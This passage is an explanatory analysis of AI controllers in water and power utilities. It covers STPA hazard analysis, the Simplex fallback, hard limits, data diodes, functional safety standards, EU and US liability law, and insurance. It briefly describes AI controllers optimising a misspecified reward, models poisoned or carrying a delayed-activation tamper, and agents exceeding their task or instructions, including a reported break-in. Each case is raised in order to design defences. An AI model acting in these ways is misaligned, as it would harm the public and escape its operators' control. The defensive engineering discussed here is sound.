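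Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. The AI controller commands the pumps and receives the level reading. The operator can overrule the AI controller and receives the alarms. Managers set the operator's rules, and the vendor supplies new versions of the model. The drawing includes people and companies because their commands can also cause a loss.

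The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four standard answers, applied here to the command to run the pumps.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The pumps stay off while the reservoir empties | The district runs dry |
| Given when it does harm | The pumps run against a closed valve | The main bursts |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The pumps reach full speed before the valve has opened | A pressure surge damages the main |
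| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The pumps keep running when the reservoir is full | Water overflows and the next peak finds less in the source |

In the last step, the analysts look for reasons the pumps might stay off. The gauge might have stuck, readings might arrive an hour late, or the reward in training might have favoured cheap electricity over a full reservoir. STPA-Sec differs from STPA only in this step, where the analysts also consider deliberate causes, such as an intruder altering the readings or poisoning the training data.

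Most of these reasons lead to the same requirement. The pumps must run whenever a second gauge, with its own wiring, shows less than one metre, whatever the AI controller commands. The utility then does not have to predict whether it will face a stuck gauge, a bad reward or a false reading.

STPA suits AI because a learned policy can cause a loss even when no part has failed. A fault tree requires a rate for "bad action by the policy", which nobody can reliably obtain because testing is limited. STPA requires only that the command be possible. Leveson and Young, who are proponents of the method, say that in comparisons STPA found the scenarios that older methods found and many more, apparently with less effort. They concede that nobody can prove a list of scenarios complete.

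### Where intent still matters

An analysis of losses shows where the station needs a barrier, but not how strong it must be. Many devices attach a checksum to each message, a short number calculated from the contents, so that the receiver can detect corruption. With a 16-bit checksum, the receiver misses random damage about once in 65,536 times. An attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum to match, and the receiver will accept it every time. A code that depends on a secret key lets the receiver detect both random damage and tampering, but it takes more computing time, and someone has to manage the keys.

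A utility that has identified 40 scenarios but can fund only ten measures also has to decide which scenarios to address first. Records of past faults help it rank the accidents, but the likelihood of an attack depends on who has a motive and can rise within a day if a war begins.

Intent also affects what engineers can publish. Safety improves when they describe faults and near misses openly, so that others can correct the same weakness. But a clear account of how to run the reservoir dry also helps attackers. CISA and its partners list network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety-related information among the data that stay valuable to an adversary for years, and a finished STPA-Sec analysis would fall into this category.

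Ten years of service without a change is good evidence that a controller is safe from accidents, but it is poor evidence of security, because attackers have had ten years to study the controller and their tools have improved.

Leveson and Young would still account for intent, but they would consider threats late, once the analysts know what could be lost. The objection therefore limits their argument more than it refutes it. A utility can find its hazards without knowing who might cause them, but it needs some idea of the attacker to choose between a checksum and a secret key.

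### When a security measure makes the plant less safe

Suppose researchers discover a flaw in the backup controller's software, and the maker issues a patch the same week. The utility's evidence that the station is safe comes from tests of the old version. If the utility installs the patch, that evidence no longer applies, and engineers need six weeks to repeat the tests.

A 0.2 per cent weekly chance that someone exploits the flaw would come to about 1.2 per cent over the six weeks. If the untested patch has a 3 per cent chance of disabling the backup, and both outcomes are equally bad, the utility should wait. During an active campaign against such controllers, the weekly chance of exploitation might be 2 per cent, or about 11 per cent over six weeks, and waiting would be worse. The utility might avoid this choice by disconnecting the controller from the network while it tests the patch.

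AI makes the conflict more frequent, because utilities retrain models as well as patch them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that continuous improvement undermines validation, because the model's behaviour moves further from what engineers tested. CISA and its partners, however, advise operators to keep updating models with new plant data. A utility can follow both if it freezes the version in service and tests each new version in a simulator before installing it, although the model in service will then always lag somewhat behind changes at the plant.

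Ordinary security measures cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. A screen that locks after five wrong passwords stops a guesser, but it can also lock out an operator who mistypes in an emergency. Encryption that delays a message by 20 milliseconds is harmless at a reservoir, but it would use up a fifth of the 100 milliseconds in which a grid's protection relays may have to clear a fault. When a security team disconnects a station from the network to stop an intruder, the operators can no longer monitor it remotely.

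Safety measures can also weaken security. Remote access lets an engineer restart a pump at night, but it also gives an intruder a way in. The conflict is smallest where the safety device is too simple to need patches. A float switch, for example, has no software. It rises and falls with the water and closes an electrical contact.

### Six design measures

The table applies six measures to the pumping station.

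| Measure | Accident it stops | Attack it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits outside the AI | The policy orders an excessive pump speed | A planted instruction leads the AI to order the same speed | A harmful command within the limits |
| Simple verified controller that takes over | The policy drains the reservoir to save money | Poisoned training data have the same effect | A false level reading that misleads both controllers |
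| Independent protection | The AI keeps pumping against a jammed valve | An intruder takes over the AI and its limits | Tampering with the protection itself |
| One-way data flow | An AI agent strays beyond its task and tries to send a command | An intruder in the vendor's cloud tries to reach the pumps | Bad advice that an operator follows |
| Staged authority | A new version misjudges ordinary demand everywhere | Crude tampering, which shows at the first station | Rare conditions, and an attacker who waits |
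| Manual fallback | The AI controller crashes | Extortionists lock it | A failure at more stations than the staff can run |

Hard limits belong in a separate device between the AI controller and the pumps, where the AI cannot change them. The device might cap pump speed at 90 per cent, allow at most four starts an hour and refuse any command to stop the pumps while the reservoir level is below 1.5 metres. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, call this supervision. Engineers work out a safe subset of actions, and a supervisor function confines the AI to it. Such limits are a poor substitute for judgement, because an AI controller could obey all of them and still hold the reservoir at only 1.6 metres just before a heatwave.

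The second row of the table describes the Simplex design. Besides the AI controller it has a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that hands control to the simple one when the plant comes close to danger. The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover, which sets its threshold:

h(switch) = h(min) + r × (T + d)

Here h(min) is the lowest acceptable level and r is the fastest rate at which the level can fall with the pumps off. T is the time between checks, and d is the time the pumps take to reach full flow. With a minimum of one metre, a fall of 0.5 metres an hour, checks every 10 minutes and pumps that take 20 minutes to reach full flow, the switch must act at 1.25 metres. If firefighting could double the rate of fall, the threshold rises to 1.5 metres. The formula holds only if the pumps at full flow can keep up with demand, which they may not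 do if a main bursts.

A Simplex design reduces the harm an AI failure can cause. A poisoned model could waste electricity every night, but it could not empty the reservoir as long as the switch and the simple controller received accurate readings. Engineers therefore have to verify the switch as carefully as the simple controller.

Egawa and Mariani describe the same arrangement as a non-AI backup, which may perform less well than the AI and may even consist of doing nothing. Where engineers know neither safe limits nor a safe backup, Egawa and Mariani would use a vote among several learned models, each with a different team, training data and hardware. This is the weakest of their options, because separately built models can still make the same errors.

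Independent protection, such as a safety instrumented system, acts directly on the plant rather than supervising the AI controller. At the station, it could be a pressure switch wired directly to the pumps' circuit breaker. The switch would protect the main even if an intruder controlled the AI, its limits and the simple controller. But the attackers at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 reached the safety controllers through an engineering computer, so separate wiring is as important as separate logic.

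Utilities can make data flow one way by installing a data diode, a device with only a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes out the data an AI system needs without giving the system lasting access. An agent like those that broke into Hugging Face could then receive the plant's readings but not reach its pumps. The drawback is that the AI can only forecast and advise, not control the plant in a closed loop. Staff must also bring in software updates, and an attacker can tamper with whatever carries them. Pendleton and colleagues note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

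Staged authority means giving an AI system control in steps. CISA and its partners advise testing the system first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic hardware that serves no customers, and only then in service. A utility with 60 stations could next let the AI advise at one station, then run a single pump there, then the whole station, and then five stations. A flaw that appeared within the first month would affect one district instead of 60. Staging works less well against an attacker, who can tamper with the model so that the change takes effect only on a later date, when the AI runs all 60 stations.

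Manual fallback depends on staff numbers. If a utility has 60 stations and 12 employees who can each run one by hand, it can cope with losing the AI at 12 stations, but a bad update that stopped the AI at all 60 would leave 48 with nobody to run them. Fixed-rule automation therefore has to be the first fallback at every station, with people for the few where that fails too. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds beforehand for returning to non-AI systems, so that staff do not have to debate this in an emergency. The employees also need recent practice at running stations by hand. Each station needs a switch on site that disconnects it from the network, because an intruder could otherwise keep sending commands while they work.

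### What the joint guidance asks of operators

CISA and its partners say that a utility should ask, before buying anything, whether an established tool would meet its needs. If it chooses AI, it should require the vendor to list the software components, including the AI, and to warn it whenever the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. It should also ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. Once the AI is in service, the utility should keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. The logs should record the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so that nobody mistakes them for an operator's.

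The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology (OT). That wording would still allow a language model to summarise alarms, or to propose a change that is reviewed by a person and then checked against a hard limit.

Alhazmi's simulation is too small a test to contradict the agencies. A language model kept a simulated chemical plant within its safety limits in every episode, but the plant needed help in only 15 of them. Fifteen successes without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of about one in five, which is twice the limit for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level.

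The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for the safety thresholds it recommends. Its fullest example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, where the stated risk of an error is replacing equipment too early. That is among the least dangerous uses of AI in a power station. Operators who want AI to open valves or switch lines get general principles but no comparable example. The agencies acknowledge that most AI standards are meant for office computing, and that AI may not meet OT's strict safety standards.

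### Standards for AI in safety functions

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the current IEC 61508 advises against AI above SIL 1 and neither recommends nor advises against it at SIL 1.

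TR 5469 contains advice, not requirements. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains the two scales in TR 5469. The usage level has six steps, from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, where AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. The technology class describes how far existing standards can cover the AI: fully in class I, partly in class II, and not at all in class III. At level D, engineers can rely on existing methods because conventional equipment performs the safety function.

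Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen, which can leak into closed spaces and ignite. Learned models estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. If the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4 per cent in air, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves regardless of the forecast. The researchers tested the models on measurements from an experimental channel, not on a ship.

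Their design separates the logic of the two systems but lets them share sensors. If a sensor sticks at a low reading, or an intruder falsifies its reading, the forecast could therefore wrongly indicate safety and the shutdown could fail to trigger. At the pumping station, the AI controller would reach level D only if it could not impair the float switch or the pressure switch, and even then the station would need separate gauges.

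The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, says the work is needed because existing general standards do not fully address AI in safety-critical systems. A later BSI notice says the document will discuss, in general terms, how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

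ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a draft in 2026. Comments on its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April. The new edition of IEC 61508 will also clarify how that standard applies to AI. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

Safety standards for AI are further ahead in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers use ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI, with the industry's older safety standards. They assign the AI-related safety requirements to the AI system and apply one of the older standards, ISO 26262, to the rest of the vehicle's electronics. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment, would add AI to the European software standard for railways.

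The technical problem would remain even with a finished standard. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify learned subsystems for safety-critical use. Until they can, a utility has a much stronger case for keeping AI out of its safety functions than for certifying it for use in them.

### When stopping is itself the harm

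Safety functions need a safe state to put the system in. A chlorine valve can close, and a train can usually stop safely, though not in a burning tunnel. Stopping a waterworks cuts off water to taps, hydrants and hospitals, and the loss of pressure can let dirty groundwater into the pipes. In San Francisco, stopping was reasonable for each robotaxi alone but blocked the streets when many did it. CISA and its partners want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", but note that each sector has its own safety states and procedures.

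For services like these, engineers can calculate how long a stop remains safe. If the reservoir holds 6,000 cubic metres when full and the district uses 250 an hour, the pumps can be off for 24 hours. An AI controller that lets the reservoir fall to 30 per cent before buying cheap night-time electricity leaves only 7.2 hours, so the utility loses more than two-thirds of its repair time before anything has failed. A hard minimum of 60 per cent would preserve 14.4 hours. Managers will be tempted to lower it, because it would raise the electricity bill every day and help only in an emergency.

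A larger reservoir would help whether a failure was accidental or deliberate, because water flows downhill from a full reservoir without any software that could malfunction or be attacked. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design of this kind ahead of protective devices, and both ahead of instructions to users. TR 5469 covers only protective devices, so an engineer who consulted nothing else could overlook the option of a larger reservoir.

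When stopping a system does harm, attackers can exploit the protection that stops it. An intruder can fake a dangerous pressure so that the pressure switch stops the pumps. Suppose the station has three switches, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given month. If any one of them can stop the pumps, the chance of a needless stop is about 3 per cent a month. If two have to agree, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent, and if one switch is dead, the other two can still stop the pumps when necessary. This calculation assumes that false alarms are accidental and independent, but an attacker could trigger all three switches at once if they share a cable.

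The utility can plan a series of reduced services instead of one safe state. The simple controller could take over from the AI. If that also failed, staff could run one pump at a fixed speed and ask residents to save water. After that, they could supply only the hospital and the hydrants. Grid operators similarly disconnect some districts to keep the others supplied. Each reduced service must last until people can restore the one above it. If replacing a poisoned model takes three weeks and the reservoir lasts a day, the simple controller must be able to run the station for three weeks in any weather.

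## Who is responsible and who pays

Suppose an AI controller wrongly disconnects a city of 500,000 people for ten hours on a January night. A patient dies at home when her ventilator loses power, and other people fall on dark stairs. Claims for these deaths and injuries total €15 million. Frozen pipes and spoiled food cost households €25 million, businesses lose €150 million in stock and sales, and a burnt-out transformer costs the utility €10 million. Who pays for these losses, €200 million in total, depends on why the controller failed, where the city is and what kind of loss each victim suffered.

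### Negligence, strict liability and crime

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Ordinary carelessness is usually enough in civil court, though not under the Model Penal Code. Some rules that protect utilities, however, require gross negligence, a much more serious failure.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Someone who omits a precaution is careless if:

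B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a winter test of the controller costs €300,000 and would remove a 1 per cent chance of the €200 million blackout. The expected loss is €2 million, more than the test costs, so skipping the test is careless. If a careful engineer would have put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is €20,000, less than the test costs, so skipping it is not careless. Courts rarely have such figures, and hardly anyone can estimate P for a learned policy.

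Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. For design defects, however, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product.

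Criminal law punishes offenders rather than compensating victims, and prosecutors must prove the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Model Penal Code, criminal mischief becomes a felony if the offender purposely causes a substantial interruption in the supply of water, gas or power. A manager who carelessly causes the same interruption does not commit that felony, but could face a different charge if someone dies. Victims seldom recover much from a convicted attacker, who may be abroad or have no money.

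### Why American utilities often escape liability

American utilities usually sell electricity under a tariff, a schedule of prices and conditions that a regulator has approved. Many tariffs exempt the utility from liability for ordinary negligence. The usual justification is that a utility must serve everyone and cannot charge more to customers who would lose more in a blackout.

People who are not customers face a second barrier, as *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co* (New York Court of Appeals, 1985) shows. On 13 July 1977 a failure of Con Edison's system left most of New York City without power for 25 hours. Julius Strauss, who was 77, lived in a building in Queens where an electric pump supplied the water. On the second day he went to the basement to get water and fell on dark, defective stairs. He had a contract with Con Edison for power to his flat, but the contract covering the stairs was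 his landlord's.

A jury in an earlier case had found Con Edison grossly negligent, partly because an employee had not followed instructions to shed load after lightning struck the system. Strauss still lost his claim against the company, by five votes to two. The majority accepted that someone might have foreseen his injury. But if he could sue, so could guests, delivery workers, shoppers and office staff, and the judges saw no rational way to limit liability once it extended beyond the contract. They relied on a 1928 decision that a water company owed nothing to the owner of a warehouse that burned down, allegedly because the hydrants had too little pressure.

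Judge Meyer objected that the majority had only assumed that such claims would ruin Con Edison. Under the majority's reasoning, he wrote, a company bears less responsibility the more people it injures. He wanted Con Edison to prove first that the claims would ruin it, and pointed out that the regulator could raise the company's prices or reduce its shareholders' return to pay them.

A rough calculation supports Meyer on injuries but not on every kind of loss. If 1,000 injured people each won $200,000, the $200 million total would cost each of 3 million customers about $67. If 8 million people each claimed $300 in lost wages, the $2.4 billion total would cost each customer $800. The court could therefore have limited liability by type of loss instead of by contract. But the majority's fear had some basis. California holds utilities liable without fault for many wildfires that their lines start,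 and the utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion in such claims.

New York judges have continued to apply the limit. New York Appellate Digest (2015) reports the case of a man who fell during a power cut in a building owned by a cooperative. He held shares in the cooperative, but that did not make him a party to its contract with Con Edison. Even customers cannot recover every loss. LexPlug's *Lilpan Food Corp. v. Consolidated Edison Co* describes a supermarket that looters attacked during the 1977 blackout. Although the supermarket was a customer, the court held that Con Edison had no duty to protect it from other people's crimes. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the grid operator ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects governments from lawsuits.

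These rules do not depend on the technology, so they would protect a utility whose AI failed just as they protect one whose dispatcher failed. A regulator can still fine the utility or refuse to let it recover its own losses through higher prices.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

Liability under European law depends on the type of loss. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software and electricity. This applies whether the software runs on a device at the plant or in a distant data centre. The directive covers products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Only people, not companies, can be the injured party.

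| Loss in the example | Amount | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injuries | €15 million | Yes, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| Household pipes and food | €25 million | Yes, unless the property is used only for work |
| Business stock and sales | €150 million | No: professional property and pure economic loss |
| The utility's transformer | €10 million | No: the injured party is a company |

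Victims could therefore recover at most €40 million of the €200 million under the directive. For the rest, they depend on contracts, national negligence law or insurance.

A utility may count as the manufacturer of an AI system it uses. Manufacturers include companies that develop a product for their own use, and companies that substantially modify someone else's product outside the original maker's control and put it into service. A utility that heavily retrains a purchased model could therefore take on the vendor's liability without realising it.

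Classifying electricity as a product matters more for surges than for blackouts, because undelivered electricity is hard to call defective. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network operator liable under the earlier product liability rules after overvoltage ruined a customer's appliances.

Claimants must still prove the defect and the causal link, which is difficult with a learned model. The preamble to the European Union's directive gives machine learning as an example of complexity. If proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the defendant rebuts it. The court also presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it must disclose. This gives vendors a reason to keep the records that investigators of an AI failure need.

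EU countries are writing the directive into national law at different speeds. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but Germany had published its act a week earlier, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order disclosure of evidence from suppliers and authorities outside the lawsuit, as well as from the parties. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Where a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

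Controllers already in service stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them, so two similar stations may fall under different laws for years. Britain is further behind. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which proposes treating software and AI as products, runs until 14 January 2027. The final report is expected in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

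### Duties under the AI Act and in Montana

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they do harm but gives victims no right to compensation. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

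An AI pump controller may not count as a safety component under the Act. The Act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers people. But its preamble describes safety components in essential utilities as parts that protect the system without being needed for it to work, such as water pressure monitors. By that description, a monitor qualifies more clearly than the AI that runs the pumps. The amending law narrows the definition from August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

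Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question. The preamble adds that this includes lacking the logging that the law requires. Because of the delay, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply until almost a year after the directive takes effect, so people seeking compensation will not be able to base the presumption on those duties before then.

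Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* includes a death and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure among these. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives providers two days to report such a disruption, ten days for a possible death and 15 days for other cases. A ten-hour blackout is serious, but a provider could argue that it is not irreversible. Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, operators in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as those in the EU's cybersecurity law NIS2, would follow those rules for everything except violations of fundamental rights.

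The United States has no comparable federal act, and Montana's law requires much less. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company whose AI controls critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy. The company does not have to write it until the system is in operation, and a plan written under federal requirements is sufficient. The section sets no penalty and creates no right to compensation. It is part of the "Right to Compute Act", whose main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing.

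An earlier version of the bill required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return the plant to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The requirement would have been more useful than a written policy, which does not restore power. In a lawsuit, the lack of a policy might still help to show that a utility had been careless.

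### One blackout in five versions

The table applies these rules to the January blackout. It shows the likely results, because few courts have yet decided cases about AI in essential utilities.

| Cause | Who may be liable, and on what standard | Who bears most of the loss in New York | Who pays for injuries and household damage in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable model error | Nobody for negligence; perhaps the vendor under strict liability | Victims and their insurers | The vendor, unless the defect was undiscoverable |
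| Ignored warning | The utility, for negligence or gross negligence | Victims, except customers who prove gross negligence | The utility under national law, and the vendor if the model was defective |
| Defect in the vendor's model | The vendor, under strict liability | The vendor for physical harm if the software counts as a product; otherwise victims | The vendor |
| Outside attack | The attacker, for a crime; the vendor or utility for weak security | Victims and insurers | The vendor if its security was defective; otherwise mostly victims |
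| Agent acting beyond its instructions | The utility for negligence; the developer under strict liability | Victims, except customers who prove gross negligence | The developer if the agent was defective |

#### A model error nobody could foresee

A European vendor can escape liability by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the vendor itself knew. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The result may depend on how precisely a court describes the defect, as foreseeability did with the robotaxis. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this model would fail in one combination of frost and wind, but engineers know that learned policies can fail outside their training data. Countries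 may abolish the defence for some types of product.

#### A warning the utility ignored

Suppose the utility's engineers had reported that the controller misjudged demand in frost, and managers postponed the repair. In New York, that report could affect claims even by people who are not customers. The judges in Strauss's case noted that the 1928 decision had left open what happens when a company shows "reckless and wanton" indifference, and they found that Con Edison's failures did not reach that level. Managers who postponed a repair after being warned would come closer to it.

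In the EU, victims would sue the utility under national negligence law. If the model was already defective when the vendor sold it, they could also sue the vendor, and the utility's delay would not reduce what the vendor owes them. The vendor could then try to recover part of the money from the utility.

#### A defect in the vendor's model

If the vendor had mislabelled the winter records in the training data, a European court would probably find a defect without asking how the mistake happened. The vendor can use a contract to limit what it owes the utility, but not what it owes an injured person. If the contract caps damages at a year's fees of €500,000, the utility bears the remaining €9.5 million of its €10 million transformer loss.

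#### An attack from outside

The attacker commits a crime, but the vendor may have to compensate the victims. A product can be defective because it is vulnerable to attack, and The Legal 500 notes that a hacker's part in the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A vendor is also liable if it fails to supply a security update that is within its control and that the product needs to stay safe. It is not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the utility did not install it. Victims therefore need to find out how the attacker got in more than they need to identify the attacker.

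#### An agent that exceeds its instructions

No court can convict an AI agent, since it is not a legal person, and its owners lack criminal intent if they never wanted the break-in. The owners may still be negligent if they gave it too much access. Blaming the software has already failed in one small case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

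*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new AI liability act. The Commission proposed rules in 2022 that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the Parliament, responded to the call for a new act by saying that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a reasonable argument against more duties for developers, but it does not help the families of the injured, because fines under the Act go to public authorities.

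### How intent decides whether an insurer pays

In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The drug company Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack. Merck's losses were apparently a side effect of an attack on Ukraine.

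A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action and that an attack on a civilian company's accounting software did not qualify. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule.

Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, including those that significantly impair a state's ability to function. An attack that disrupted one town's water pressure would probably still be insured, but one that blacked out a country might not be. Insurance therefore gives less protection as the harm grows, which is the same problem Judge Meyer criticised in the law.

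An insurer normally has to prove on the balance of probabilities that an exclusion applies. The unfamiliar login that raised the chance of an attack to 17 per cent would not be enough, and even proof of an attack would not show that a state was behind it.

Intent can also affect insurance cover when no state is involved. Under a standard property clause that the Lloyd's Market Association published in 2019, the insurer pays for a fire caused by a software error, but not for one caused by a malicious act. The utility in the example could recover the cost of its transformer if the controller's mistake set it alight, but not if an intruder had given the same command. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured expected or intended, so the utility could be uninsured for that harm if a manager was sure that a district would run out of water.

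The AI exclusions of 2026 depend instead on the technology used. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause for some of its policies for professionals and directors, which excludes any use of AI. A clause limited to generative AI would probably apply to an agent based on a language model, but perhaps not to a learned pump controller that produces only commands. A utility whose policy included the broader clause could lose its cover for all five versions of the blackout.

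Insurers are right to be cautious, because clients that use the same model may all suffer losses at once. If 10,000 clients each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss in a year, an insurer expects ten claims and can charge for them. If all 10,000 use the same model, the insurer may have 999 years without a claim and then 10,000 claims in one year. The average is still ten claims a year, but few insurers could survive 10,000 at once.

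### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Society must then either give up such machines or accept harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for.

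The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when the error was unforeseeable. In the other four versions, somebody ignored a warning, sold a defective model, attacked the utility or gave an agent too much access. Even with an unforeseeable error, people decided to put an unpredictable controller in charge of a city's supply with no hard limits or simple backup. They could have limited the damage even though they could not control the particular action. The gap is real, but much narrower than the technology's unpredictability suggests.

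In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

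After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, although its engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that monitoring automation tends to produce. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's relatives within weeks of the crash.

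Elish's argument only partly answers Matthias, because both problems can occur together. If nobody had enough control, investigators may be even more tempted to blame the person who was closest. A dispatcher who needs 100 seconds to check a recommendation but has only 20 lacks that control, yet is close enough to be blamed. Human oversight under the AI Act could put more dispatchers in this position unless regulators also ask whether they had the time, information and authority to intervene.

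Strict liability can compensate victims who would otherwise go unpaid, without settling who deserves blame. Victims would not need to prove that a vendor was careless, and the vendor would gain less by accusing the dispatcher. But strict liability would not satisfy people who think somebody should be punished, and under the EU directive it does not cover most of the cost of a blackout.

Developers object that strict liability could discourage AI that makes supply safer overall. Suppose a city would have ten such blackouts in a decade with fixed rules and four with AI. Preventing six blackouts at €200 million each saves the city €1.2 billion, but the AI's vendor has to pay €40 million for each of the other four, or €160 million in total, and adds this to its price. A utility that was liable for its own blackouts would be willing to pay the extra. A utility that the law protects from most claims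 would pay more for the controller and save little, so it might keep the fixed rules. Strict liability for vendors therefore works best if utilities are also liable for some of the harm their blackouts cause.

A national blackout could bankrupt whoever was liable. Nuclear law offers one model. A plant's operator is liable even if it was not at fault, usually up to a fixed limit, and must hold insurance or other funds. Victims do not have to find out which supplier was to blame. Lawmakers creating a similar scheme for electricity would have to decide who pays for losses above the limit, which in practice would probably be taxpayers or the victims themselves.
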